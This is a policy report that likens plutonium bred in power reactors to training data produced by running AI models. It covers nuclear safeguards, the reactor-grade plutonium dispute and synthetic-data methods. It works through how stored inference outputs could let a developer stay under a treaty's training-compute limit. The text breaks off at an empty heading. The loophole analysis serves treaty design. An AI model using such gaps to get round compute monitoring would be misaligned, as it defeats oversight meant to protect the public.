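# Plutonium from civilian power reactors as an analogy for training data generated by AI inference

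## What the comparison asks, and the terms it uses

Some proposed treaties on artificial intelligence (AI) would restrict the training of new models but let people keep running existing ones. Running a language model produces text, which developers can use to train other models. Such a treaty would therefore allow people to produce training data, whether or not its drafters intended that.

Nuclear regulators face a version of this difficulty. A power reactor makes plutonium as it runs, and plutonium can serve as the explosive material of a nuclear weapon. States operate power reactors anyway, and in most countries international inspectors keep track of the plutonium. Anyone drafting a training limit (a rule that bans, licenses or triggers duties for training above a stated amount of computation) faces a similar question about inference, the running of a trained model, because inference can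 generate training data. The limit could treat inference as a permitted use, which it allows and does not count against any allowance, or as a production step, which it counts, licenses or bans because it makes the material of concern.

A draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, illustrates the problem. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require inspectors' approval for those above 10²². Running existing models would remain lawful on monitored chips. The commentary gives ChatGPT as an example of legitimate use, and the article on monitoring contrasts "permitted inference" with "prohibited training".

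Suppose a company spends a year running a permitted model, stores its best answers, and then trains a new model on them in a run just below the ban's limit. The draft requires the company to open its training data to inspectors before the run begins, so they would see the stored answers and could refuse to allow the run. But the year of inference changed no model's parameters, so on a plain reading of the draft's definition of a training run, it doesn't count toward the limit.

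Whether that matters depends on how much good data can improve the model produced by a training run of fixed size. Scher and colleagues observe that models trained at a given scale grow more capable as algorithms and data improve. They worry about inference for a different reason, which is that running a model might cause catastrophic harm or automate much of AI research. In either case, controls would have to cover inference as well as training. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to do either. A model too weak to do research on its own might still write text worth training on, so stored text is a separate issue.

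### The nuclear terms

In a nuclear reactor, atoms of a heavy element split when neutrons strike them. Each split releases heat and more neutrons, which split more atoms. A material is fissile if it can sustain this chain reaction even with slow neutrons, and the fissile materials that matter most for weapons are uranium-235 and plutonium-239. A power reactor holds the reaction steady and uses the heat to drive turbines, while in a bomb the reaction multiplies within a tiny fraction of a second.

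A state can get fissile material for a weapon by enriching uranium or by taking plutonium from a reactor. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 in the uranium, typically with centrifuges. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes plutonium as a by-product of the reactor's operation that becomes usable in weapons after reprocessing isolates it.

Spent fuel is used fuel discharged from a reactor. It contains plutonium mixed with intensely radioactive waste, whose radiation makes the fuel dangerous to handle and so gives the plutonium some protection against theft. Reprocessing chemically separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel. The resulting separated plutonium no longer has the protection of the waste's radiation.

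Baker writes that acquiring weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon, while design and assembly are relatively simple. Uranium and plutonium are also unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and emit radiation. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) therefore focuses on the material, using accounting, monitoring and inspection measures known as "safeguards". Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise never to make them and accept IAEA safeguards. Each state declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors check the declaration by counting, weighing and sampling the material, and they use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits.

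### The AI terms

In this report, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called parameters. The largest language models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. A language model reads and writes tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word or part of a longer one. During inference, the parameters stay fixed while the model takes in a sequence of tokens, computes which token is likely to come next, adds one to the sequence, and repeats.

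Training changes a model's parameters. In pre-training, usually the first stage, a program repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computation that optimises a model's parameters by a search or learning method. This includes pre-training, later fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the scores on its attempts guide the changes to its parameters. The model produces each attempt, called a rollout, by inference, so reinforcement learning includes inference.

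Regulators and researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP (floating-point operations), a count of arithmetic steps. Scher and colleagues estimate that sixteen H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip), which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, assuming low-precision arithmetic and half the chips' peak speed. Inference also uses FLOP and can run on the same chips as training.

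Synthetic data is training data generated by a model. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. Rejection sampling means generating many outputs and keeping only those that pass a check.

### The correspondence, and the trouble with reprocessing

| Nuclear power | AI |
|---|---|
| Operating a power reactor | Serving a model to users (inference) |
| Electricity | Answers to users |
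| Plutonium in spent fuel | Stored outputs |
| Reprocessing | Selecting outputs, or the training run itself |
| A nuclear weapon | A more capable model |
| IAEA safeguards | Monitoring of AI chips and their use |

The comparison is awkward in one respect. A reactor supplies electricity while the plutonium stays in the fuel, in the operator's custody, but a language model's useful product and the material of concern are the same text. The answer a customer pays for can go straight into a training set, and both the customer and the operator hold a copy. A rule could require a reactor's owner to leave the plutonium in the fuel without reducing the electricity supply, but it is hard to see how a rule could prevent the text from being produced without stopping the service.

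Reprocessing is where the correspondence splits, and most of the question turns on which way one takes it.

Selecting outputs is one candidate for the counterpart of reprocessing. An AI service generates a lot of text that would be useless for training a better model, just as spent fuel is mostly material other than plutonium. A developer who generates a hundred attempts at a problem and keeps the four that pass a check has concentrated the useful fraction, as a reprocessing plant does. The selected dataset then corresponds to separated plutonium. If this is right, inference followed by selection would be a production step, and a limit that applies only to training would come one step too late, like a treaty that banned bombs but did not count separated plutonium.

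The true counterpart of reprocessing may be the training run. Stored text, however well chosen, gives a model no new ability until a training run uses it to update the model's parameters. If that run has to be large, expensive and visible, then like reprocessing it is the hard step between a permitted by-product and the thing the treaty exists to prevent. The training limit already controls that step. Ordinary inference can then remain permitted, just as a reactor can run for decades without anyone reprocessing its fuel.

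Neither selection nor the training run matches reprocessing closely. Selection can take very little work (a short program can check the answer to a sum), whereas a reprocessing plant is a large chemical works with heavy shielding. Raw outputs also have nothing like the radiation that protects spent fuel, and a developer can train on them without selecting at all. The training run does more than separate material. It produces the finished model, so it resembles reprocessing and building the weapon in one step, with no stage in between at which an inspector might find the separated material. In reinforcement learning, selection and training nearly merge, because one program generates the rollouts, scores them and updates the model in a continuous loop.

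A more useful test, I think most engineers would accept, is how much difficulty remains after each step.

According to Baker, relatively little work remains to build a weapon once the plutonium is in hand. If a developer with a well-selected dataset can produce a dangerous model with a training run far below the limit, then selecting the data was the hard part, and a limit on training alone will not cover the project. If the developer still needs a run above the limit, the limit covers the project whatever the dataset contains. The size of the run needed may well differ from case to case. Copying a strong model's skills into a smaller one by distillation may take only a modest run, while surpassing the best existing model may still take a very large one.

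Time matters as well as size. Scher and colleagues use the term "breakout time" for how long it takes to build superintelligence once an attempt begins. A state that leaves the NPT with separated plutonium has less work left to build a weapon than one with only spent fuel. A stock of selected data might shorten an AI breakout in the same way, even if every earlier training run had obeyed the limit.

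### Earlier comparisons between nuclear control and AI

Writers on AI governance have often drawn on nuclear control, but they have usually compared nuclear material with chips rather than with data, as this report does. Baker compares keeping verified accounts of uranium with keeping verified accounts of high-end AI chips. He concludes that, with substantial preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying rules on large-scale training would be reduced to ones that nuclear arms control has already managed. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, likens computing power to fissile material because the amount of computing power largely determines what an AI system can do, as the amount of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. It treats data as less open to direct control because data is intangible. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an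 IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an agreement modelled on the NPT that would let states trade in advanced chips only if they accepted oversight of their AI industry.

There are good reasons to compare chips with nuclear material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists four similarities: both have civilian and military uses, both require a lot of capital, inspectors can count both, and both come from a concentrated supply chain. Text also has civilian and military uses, but it shares little else on that list. The same paper points out that anyone with access to a model's parameters can copy them without the physical constraints that apply to fissile material. That objection applies equally to a stored dataset.

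AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* takes the objection further, arguing that AI has no counterpart to plutonium or enriched uranium because governments cannot deny people access to any of its inputs as easily. Computing power comes closest. If this is right, stored outputs resemble plutonium in how they arise but hardly at all in how anyone could control them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that arms-control inspectors rely on physical measurements that trained experts can validate independently, and that AI has no equivalent way to detect harm in advance.

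Those objections are strong reasons not to adopt the nuclear rules whole, but weaker reasons not to check outputs in some other way. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking that AI models and their outputs have the origin their developer claims as one goal of verification, although many of the technologies it would use for this still need to be built or seriously tested.

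Another way to map the fuel cycle onto AI is to treat training as uranium enrichment, chips as the centrifuges and data as the uranium feed. This mapping suits training data that comes from human writing, which is gathered from an existing source, as uranium is mined. It has no equivalent of the reactor, a permitted machine that makes the feedstock as it runs.

In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain. The lessons reported there do not include a comparison between reactor plutonium and the outputs of inference. The nearest wording is in a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which mentions spent fuel reprocessing and model training and deployment in the same passage to argue that both technologies need finite physical inputs. Searches of a preprint server and the wider web found no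 work that develops the comparison, but these searches were limited and could easily have missed one.

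## How a power reactor makes plutonium

The comparison with AI starts from the claim that nuclear power inevitably produces plutonium. This is true of reactors that run on uranium, because of the fuel's composition.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, forms of one element with different numbers of neutrons. Less than 1% of it is fissile uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which slow neutrons do not split. Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water as coolant and usually need fuel enriched to 3–5% uranium-235. That fuel is still at least 95% uranium-238.

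### From uranium-238 to plutonium-239

When a nucleus of uranium-238 captures a neutron, it becomes uranium-239, which has a half-life of about 23 minutes, meaning that half of any quantity decays in that time. In each decay, a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus gives off an electron (beta decay). The extra proton makes the atom a different element, neptunium-239, which also undergoes beta decay, with a half-life of about 2.4 days, and becomes plutonium-239. Two weeks after the captures, about 98% of the neptunium has turned into plutonium. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so it stays in the fuel unless another neutron strikes it.

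Operators cannot prevent the first step, in which uranium-238 absorbs a neutron. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and a steady chain reaction needs exactly one of them to cause the next fission. The rest escape or are absorbed by other nuclei. Uranium-238 absorbs many of them because it makes up most of the fuel.

A designer could remove the uranium-238, but that would leave highly enriched uranium, which is itself weapon material. *Reactor-Grade and Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Nuclear Explosives* (US Department of Energy, 1997) rates highly enriched uranium as even more attractive than plutonium to a weapon maker with limited technology. Thorium could replace the uranium-238, but the reactor would then breed uranium-233, another fissile material. *Plutonium isotopics* (Carlson, Bardsley and colleagues, 1997) notes that uranium-233 raises similar safeguards questions.

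Plutonium-239 is fissile, so it starts contributing to the chain reaction as soon as it forms. According to *Plutonium*, a reference page by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, well over half of the plutonium created in a light-water reactor fissions before the fuel comes out, and it supplies about a third of the reactor's heat. In heavy-water reactors such as Canada's CANDU design, plutonium supplies about 60% of the heat.

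The inventory in La Radioactivité's *Spent fuel composition* allows a rough check of how much plutonium splits inside the reactor. A tonne of fresh fuel with 35 kg of uranium-235 contains about 965 kg of uranium-238. At discharge, the fuel contains 941 kg of uranium-238, 10 kg of uranium-235 and about 33 kg of fission products, the fragments of split atoms. If it also contains about 10 kg of plutonium, that accounts for 10 of the 24 kg of uranium-238 lost. Most of the other 14 kg must have turned into plutonium and then split, although a little uranium-238 splits directly or ends up as other heavy elements.

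### A year's output

A reactor that sends one gigawatt of electricity to the grid produces about three gigawatts of heat. If it runs for 90% of the year, that comes to nearly 1,000 gigawatt-days of heat. If the fuel's burnup, the energy drawn from each tonne, is 50 gigawatt-days, the reactor discharges about 20 tonnes of spent fuel a year. If 1% of that is plutonium, the year's output is about 200 kg.

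The IAEA's significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg. *Proliferation aspects of plutonium recycling* (Pellaud, 2002) describes this as roughly what a state needs for its first nuclear device, allowing for losses in processing and manufacture. A gigawatt reactor discharges about 200 kg of plutonium a year, or 25 significant quantities. The World Nuclear Association gives a higher figure of up to 290 kg, or 36 significant quantities, in about 25 tonnes of spent fuel. Its figure is higher because it assumes a lower burnup, which means more spent fuel, and a plutonium content of 1.15%. The Association puts world production at about 70 tonnes of plutonium a year, or nearly 9,000 significant quantities.

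All of this plutonium leaves the reactor inside fuel assemblies, large bundles of metal-clad rods that inspectors can count. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Benchmark on Dose Rate Calculations for Irradiated Assembly* (2023) uses an example assembly that contains 469 kg of uranium when new. At 1% plutonium, two such assemblies hold more than one significant quantity.

### Burnup and the grades of plutonium

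When a neutron enters a plutonium-239 nucleus, the nucleus splits about two-thirds of the time. Otherwise it captures the neutron and becomes plutonium-240. Slow neutrons rarely split plutonium-240, so it accumulates, and further captures produce plutonium-241 and plutonium-242. Plutonium-238 builds up through a separate chain that begins with uranium-235. The longer the fuel stays in the reactor, the smaller the share of plutonium-239, the isotope that weapon makers want.

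The weapons-grade figures in the table below come from *Explosive Properties of Reactor-Grade Plutonium* (Mark, von Hippel and Lyman, 2009), and the others come from the World Nuclear Association. Magnox reactors were an early British type that ran on natural uranium. Pressurised-water reactors are the most common type of light-water reactor.

| Origin of the plutonium | Burnup (gigawatt-days per tonne) | Plutonium-239 | Plutonium-240 |
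|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-grade | Very low | 94% | 6% |
| Magnox reactor | 3 | 80% | 17% |
| Magnox reactor | 5 | 69% | 25% |
| Pressurised-water reactor | 33 | 57% | 23% |
| Pressurised-water reactor | 53 | 50% | 24% |

Burnup is a good guide to quality only within one type of reactor. Plutonium from a Magnox reactor at 5 gigawatt-days per tonne has a slightly higher share of plutonium-240 than plutonium from a pressurised-water reactor at 33, because the two reactors differ in fuel and design. Most of the loss of quality happens early. In the pressurised-water reactor, a further 20 gigawatt-days per tonne lowers the share of plutonium-239 by only about six percentage points.

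In American usage, weapons-grade plutonium is about 93% plutonium-239, fuel-grade is between 80% and 93%, and reactor-grade is anything below 80%. Other writers define the grades by plutonium-240 content instead, and start reactor-grade at 18% or 19%.

A state that wants weapons-grade plutonium from a reactor has to take the fuel out early. According to the World Nuclear Association, fuel stays in a military production reactor for two to three months and reaches a burnup of about 0.1 gigawatt-days per tonne, compared with about three years and 45 gigawatt-days per tonne in a power reactor. At the lower burnup, a reactor uses about 450 times as much fuel for the same heat, which no electricity company would choose to do. Early discharge is therefore a warning sign. It is easier to notice at a light-water reactor, which has to shut down to refuel, than at a CANDU or Magnox reactor, which can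 refuel while running. Britain used its Magnox stations at Calder Hall and Chapelcross to supply electricity to the grid and plutonium to its weapons programme.

Discharging fuel early does not prove that an operator wants plutonium for weapons, because operators also do it for innocent reasons, such as a defective assembly or the end of a new reactor's first cycle. Pellaud counted nearly 100 kg of weapons-grade plutonium and about 5,000 kg of fuel-grade plutonium in light-water spent fuel under IAEA safeguards. Carlson and colleagues argue that anyone planning to divert plutonium would take low-burnup material first, and that this material merits stricter safeguards. They add that North Korea might have gone on accumulating weapons-grade plutonium legally if it had complied fully with its safeguards agreement.

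In AI inference, the counterpart of early discharge would be running a model in a way that made commercial sense only for producing training data.

### The dispute over reactor-grade plutonium

Ordinary operation leaves plutonium of the poorest quality for weapons, and specialists have argued for decades about how much protection that gives. (American planners had already hoped in 1946 that "denaturing" could make plutonium safe to hand out.)

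The unwanted isotopes make the plutonium harder to use in a weapon. Plutonium-240 fissions spontaneously and releases neutrons, which can start the chain reaction too early, and the weapon then blows itself apart before much of the plutonium has split. Plutonium-238 gives off a lot of heat. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241, whose gamma rays expose anyone who handles the material. According to Mark and colleagues, reactor-grade plutonium emits over five times as many neutrons and more than four times as much heat as the same mass of weapons-grade plutonium.

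J. Carson Mark, who wrote the main text of that paper, had headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, from 1947 to 1972. His central point is that an early start can reduce the yield only to a certain minimum. For a device as simple as the one the United States tested in July 1945, he put that minimum at a few per cent of the intended yield, equivalent to hundreds of tons of high explosive. With reactor-grade plutonium, most explosions would have yields near the minimum, but he still considered them severely damaging. He concluded that an effective simple design would not be appreciably harder to develop with reactor-grade plutonium than with weapons-grade, and that separated plutonium of every grade needs essentially the same safeguards.

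The US Department of Energy reached a similar view in 1997. It put the minimum yield somewhat higher, at one or a few kilotons, and noted that a one-kiloton bomb would have about a third of the destructive radius of the Hiroshima weapon. It wrote that advanced nuclear states could make reactor-grade weapons that perform about as well as ordinary ones. It acknowledged the extra heat and radiation but thought neither was prohibitive, even for a developing state or a group smaller than a state.

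The American government disclosed in 1977 that it had successfully exploded a device with reactor-grade plutonium in 1962, and it released a few more details in 1994 (Jones, 2013, *1962 Nuclear Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*). The underground test in Nevada used British plutonium and had a yield below 20 kilotons. A Department of Energy fact sheet, *Additional Information Concerning Underground Nuclear Weapon Test of Reactor-Grade Plutonium*, presents the test as confirmation that reactor-grade plutonium works in a nuclear explosive.

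That evidence is weaker than it looks because the meaning of "reactor-grade" has changed. Pellaud, who headed the IAEA's safeguards department from 1993 to 1999, writes that until the 1970s the term covered all plutonium with more than 7% plutonium-240. Before 1962, the British stations ran at burnups too low to reach today's threshold. He says the test material contained around 12% plutonium-240, which would now make it fuel-grade, although his source is a private communication. The World Nuclear Association also thinks the material fell short of the present definition. If they are right, the test showed little about plutonium from light-water reactors, which contains about twice as much plutonium-240.

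Pellaud accepts that reactor-grade plutonium can explode in theory, but his wider objection is that Mark brushes aside the engineering difficulties. Quoting the American physicist Alexander DeVolpi, he lists ten, including the greater mass, the unpredictable yield, the high surface temperature and the need for extensive testing of chemical explosives. Mark's figures also assume a burnup of 33 gigawatt-days per tonne. Reactors now exceed 50, and at that level the heat problem would be considerably worse. Pellaud knows of no nuclear explosion, among more than 2,000 since 1945, that used reactor-grade plutonium as now defined. He thinks a state starting from nothing would prefer to enrich uranium, as South Africa and Iraq did.

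Others share his doubts. The Science Council's *Bombs, Reprocessing, and Reactor-Grade Plutonium* calls the worry "overblown" and traces much of it to Mark's article and the 1962 test. The World Nuclear Association is less consistent, calling reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable for use in a bomb" in one passage and accepting in another that it can certainly be made to explode.

Both sides agree that weapon makers prefer purer material. The US Department of Energy notes that every state with plutonium weapons chose weapons-grade, and that in the 1980s the United States considered spending billions of dollars on a plant to upgrade reactor-grade plutonium. But these states could get the better material, so their choices are poor evidence about a state that has tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium and no purer plutonium. Jones (2018), in *Reactor-Grade Plutonium and Nuclear Weapons*, makes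 a similar argument against any sharp division between usable and unusable plutonium.

I think the evidence supports Mark on whether the material needs safeguards, while Pellaud has a reasonable case that inspectors should give low-burnup material more attention. The difference in grade removes little of the problem, even under Pellaud's own proposal. He would double the significant quantity to 16 kg for plutonium with 17% to 30% plutonium-240, and nearly stop checking material above 30%. By that measure, 200 kg of typical light-water plutonium is still more than 12 significant quantities. International rules have not adopted his proposal and require the same safeguards for all plutonium except material with more than 80% plutonium-238, which generates too much heat for a stable weapon.

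### The radiation barrier

These arguments about grade all concern separated plutonium. Before separation, gamma rays from the fission products give the plutonium some protection.

American regulators and the IAEA treat a fuel assembly as "self-protecting" if a person one metre away would receive at least one sievert (a unit of radiation dose) per hour. *Used Fuel Storage Security*, by Durán, Garrett and Garrett, traces the American figure to a dose of 3.5 sieverts, the middle of the range then thought to kill half of those exposed. An intruder would receive that dose over about three hours, and officials rounded the resulting rate to one sievert per hour.

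The best recent dose rates come from the Nuclear Energy Agency's benchmark, in which nine institutes calculated the radiation from the same fuel and checked their methods against measurements from the 1980s. The table gives the results for uranium fuel from a pressurised-water reactor at a burnup of 33 gigawatt-days per tonne. The last column gives the time needed, at each dose rate, to receive 4.5 sieverts, a common estimate of the dose that kills half of those exposed.

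| Years since discharge | Dose rate at one metre (sieverts per hour) | Time to receive 4.5 sieverts |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7 | 32 | 8 minutes |
| 30 | 5.8 | 47 minutes |
| 100 | About 1 | 4.5 hours |

These figures are lower than those officials long relied on. *Dose rate estimates from irradiated light-water-reactor fuel assemblies in air* (Lloyd, Sheaffer and Sutcliffe, 1994) gave 13 to 15 sieverts per hour for similar fuel after 30 years. Its method deliberately overestimated the dose rate, which is prudent for protecting workers but overstates the protection against theft. On the new figures, the fuel still stays above the threshold for about a century. After the first few decades, the radiation comes mainly from caesium-137 and strontium-90, whose half-lives are about 30 years, so the dose rate roughly halves every 30 years.

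The threshold is also based on the assumption that a thief wants to survive. Durán and colleagues cite research which found that disabling an intruder within minutes takes about 100 sieverts per hour, and commercial fuel drops below that level within its first decade. They conclude that planners of very long-term storage should not count on self-protection at all. The radiation is even less of an obstacle to a government that owns the fuel and has shielded equipment, and it protects best against casual theft in the early decades.

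Even without the radiation, nobody could make a bomb directly from spent fuel. Only about 1% of it is plutonium, and most of the rest is uranium-238, which prevents the fast chain reaction a weapon needs when the plutonium is this dilute. Someone first has to reprocess the fuel to extract the plutonium chemically, which works because plutonium and uranium are different elements and react differently. Chemistry cannot separate plutonium-239 from plutonium-240, because they are isotopes of the same element, so the extracted plutonium has the same mixture of isotopes as the plutonium in the spent fuel.

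The plutonium lasts far longer than the radiation barrier. In a century, the dose rate falls to about a thirtieth of its level at four years, while less than 0.5% of the plutonium-239 decays. High-burnup fuel will still yield poor weapons material once it has cooled. Pellaud worried about low-burnup fuel in underground repositories, which he called "bomb plutonium mines". He wanted operators to reprocess this fuel together with high-burnup fuel instead of burying it.

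## How inference makes training data

A power reactor makes plutonium whether or not its operator wants any. Inference produces some training data in a similar way, as a by-product of a paid service. Developers also run models purely to generate training data, and most well-documented cases are of this kind.

Inference produces training data in four ways. A provider can store conversations from an ordinary service, and a developer can have a finished model write a corpus (a body of training text). The other two are rejection sampling and reinforcement learning rollouts.

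### Stored conversations

When a customer asks a chatbot a question, the provider can keep a copy of the question and the model's answer. To turn these records into training data, the provider removes personal details and duplicates, picks out the exchanges that went well, and formats them as examples. Customers unintentionally do some of the selection. For instance, a programmer in effect marks suggested code as good by keeping it, or as bad by asking the same question again. Generating the answers takes no extra computation, because the provider would have run the service anyway.

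Google's chief executive says in *I/O 2026* (Pichai, 2026) that the company's own developer tools were processing over three trillion tokens a day by May 2026, up from half a trillion in March. He says this created a "powerful feedback loop" that helped improve the Gemini 3.5 model, but he doesn't say whether Google trained the model on the stored text or used it to find faults.

What customers write may be more valuable as training data than the model's replies. *Phi-4 Technical Report* (Abdin, Eldan and colleagues, 2024) describes how Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers found that questions written by people were substantially more effective for training than questions written by a model. They could replace poor answers with generated ones, but good questions were harder to replace. Nuclear power has no equivalent, because people who buy electricity add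 nothing to the fuel.

### Corpora written on purpose

Phi-4, from December 2024, is a well-documented early example of a model trained largely on synthetic data. Abdin and colleagues started from "seeds", passages of web pages, books and code that they had scored for factual content and reasoning. A model rewrote the seeds as exercises, discussions and worked problems, and in some cases criticised and revised its own drafts. This produced 50 types of dataset, totalling about 400 billion tokens. Training covered about 10 trillion tokens, most of them synthetic, so it must have repeated the same synthetic text many times. The seeds had to be clean, because small errors in them severely degraded the documents derived from them.

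SYNTH is a more extreme case. The company PleIAs and its academic partners released this corpus of almost 80 billion tokens and trained models on it alone. *It's All Training* (2026) describes the method. The team took 58,698 Wikipedia articles and fine-tuned two small models on examples from a leading model. The first small model wrote about a hundred questions for each passage, with the difficulty, style, language and kind of person asking chosen at random. The second received each question with its source passage and a related passage, and wrote out reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged reply, so that models trained on SYNTH would not learn to answer everything confidently.

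Larger projects mostly rephrase existing text. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose data supplier, DatologyAI, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, 20 times as many as Microsoft made for phi-4. About 6.5 trillion of them came from web pages, which a model turned into questions and answers, rewrote as a teacher would, or reorganised to pack in more information. Another trillion were in languages other than English, and about 800 billion were code.

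*Mellum2 Technical Report*, *A.X K2 Technical Report* and *Motif 3* (all 2026) describe similar ingredients in less detail.

| Model | Training data (trillions of tokens) | Synthetic data that the developer describes |
|---|---|---|
| phi-4 (December 2024) | 10 | 400 billion tokens, used repeatedly |
| Trinity Large (February 2026) | 17 | Over 8 trillion tokens generated by rephrasing |
| Mellum2 (May 2026) | 10.6 | Code questions, reviews, rewrites and translations |
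| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 8.2 | Text from stronger open models and in-house ones |
| Motif 3 (August 2026) | 12.5 | Question-and-answer pairs |
| PleIAs's 600-million-parameter model (September 2026) | About 0.16 | All of it, from a corpus of almost 80 billion tokens |

The developers of A.X K2 and Motif 3 also drew heavily on Nemotron, a family of public datasets from Nvidia that includes model-written text. Some of the inference behind their training data therefore happened earlier, at another company.

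A developer that controls the generating model can save the probabilities behind its text as well as the text itself. At each step a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a student model can learn from these as well as from the token chosen. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early example of this form of distillation, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters, and its training took 3% of the computation used to train the teacher. In 2025 Meta used a large model called Behemoth to train the smaller Llama 4 models in a similar way.

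Inference can also improve a corpus by helping to select its text, without generating any of it. Abdin and colleagues had a language model label about a million items, trained small classifiers on the labels, and used the classifiers to pick the best pages from bulk copies of the web.

### Selecting outputs with a checker

Rejection sampling needs a checker, such as a program that compares the final number with a known answer, or a set of tests that the developer runs on generated code.

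If a model solves a problem with probability p, it needs 1/p attempts on average for each success. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, that chance is 63% after 100 attempts and 95% after 300. A model that rarely succeeds on any one attempt can therefore produce correct solutions to nearly all the problems in a class, if the developer pays for enough attempts.

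The checker limits how good the resulting data can be. An attempt can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still pass. Many questions also come without a reliable answer. For these, Abdin and colleagues generated several independent answers to each question. They dropped questions on which every answer agreed, as too easy, and those on which the answers were entirely inconsistent, as too hard or ambiguous. For the rest, they treated the most common answer as correct. This removes occasional mistakes, but a mistake that the model makes most of the time would be accepted as the correct answer.

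### Rollouts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained generates its own data, and each updated version produces the next batch of rollouts. A developer can delete the rollouts after each update, so a finished dataset may never exist.

The classic example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind described in 2017. It learned by playing against itself, without human games, and surpassed every earlier Go program. For each move, a search procedure used the neural network to explore possible continuations and found a better move than the network alone would have chosen. Training then adjusted the network towards that move. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study for the European Commission's research centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues argue that the positions from these games would lose much of their value for training a different network, because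 they depended on what AlphaGo Zero could do at the time.

The same method now trains language models to reason. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, released in January 2025, scored about 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 updates. Epoch AI estimates that this stage used one-fifth as much computation as pre-training. The tasks can be synthetic too. For Kimi K2, another 2025 model, the developers had models generate whole practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes.

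A language model's attempts are easier to reuse than AlphaGo Zero's positions. A correct worked solution can teach another model, and developers already add reasoning text from DeepSeek's R1 to pre-training data, according to *It's All Training*. That text came from a finished model, but developers could also build a pre-training corpus from good rollouts saved during reinforcement learning.

### What generation costs

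Engineers estimate that generating a token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter and that training on a token takes about 6. Active parameters are the ones a model uses for a given token. Trinity Large, for example, has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion at a time. The 2 FLOP are one multiplication and one addition. Training repeats that calculation and then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about 4 more FLOP per active parameter.

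For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes 2N floating-point operations, and training on it once takes 6N. If the developer keeps only some of the output, each kept token takes more than 2N operations to produce, because the discarded tokens also had to be generated.

| Share of output kept | Generation cost per kept token | Compared with training on it once |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2N | One-third |
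| One-third | 6N | Equal |
| 4% | 50N | 8 times |
| 1% | 200N | 33 times |
| 0.1% | 2,000N | 333 times |

The ratio of generation compute to training compute also rises in proportion to the generator's size relative to the student's, and falls when the student trains on the same text more than once. If the generator has G active parameters, the student has S, the developer keeps a share k of the generated text, and the student trains on the kept text e times, generation takes G/(3Ske) times as much compute as training.

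For AlphaGo Zero, near the bottom of the table, Erben and colleagues give 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to generate a move and 10¹¹ FLOP to train on it, a ratio of 540. They round this to two orders of magnitude, although it is closer to three. If evaluating the network once takes a third as much compute as a training step, the search made about 1,600 evaluations per move.

Phi-4 is much nearer the top. Epoch AI estimates that generating its synthetic data took about 25% as much computation as its pre-training, and calls this a relatively extreme case. By the rule of 6, pre-training took about 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP, so generating the data took about 2.1 × 10²³, or roughly 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each of the 400 billion tokens. That would fit a generator with about 260 billion active parameters if the team had discarded none of the output. This is only a check that the estimate is plausible, because OpenAI has not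 published the size of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI names as the generator.

These figures put phi-4 close to the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Pre-training alone is just below the limit, and including data generation brings the total to about 1.05 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just above it. Both estimates are too rough to establish whether phi-4 would exceed the limit, but whether a rule counts data generation could determine if a project of this size does.

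By the same rule, pre-training the newer Trinity Large took about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Sirovatka and colleagues say that DatologyAI built on its earlier rephrasing method, BeyondWeb. DatologyAI had reported diminishing returns from generators larger than about 3 billion parameters with that method. A generator of that size could write 8 trillion tokens with about 5 × 10²² FLOP, or 4% of the pre-training computation, not counting the computation needed to read the source text. That would be 20 times as much synthetic text as phi-4's, with about a quarter of the computation.

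Generating SYNTH probably took more compute than training any one of PleIAs's models on it. The generators that the paper names have 8 and 12 billion parameters. If models of those sizes wrote the whole corpus, they used between 1.3 and 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. The main model, with about 600 million parameters, needed about 5.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, so generation used two to three times as much compute as training. The corpus is public, however, and each further model trained on it reduces the generation compute per model.

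### Tokens served and tokens worth keeping

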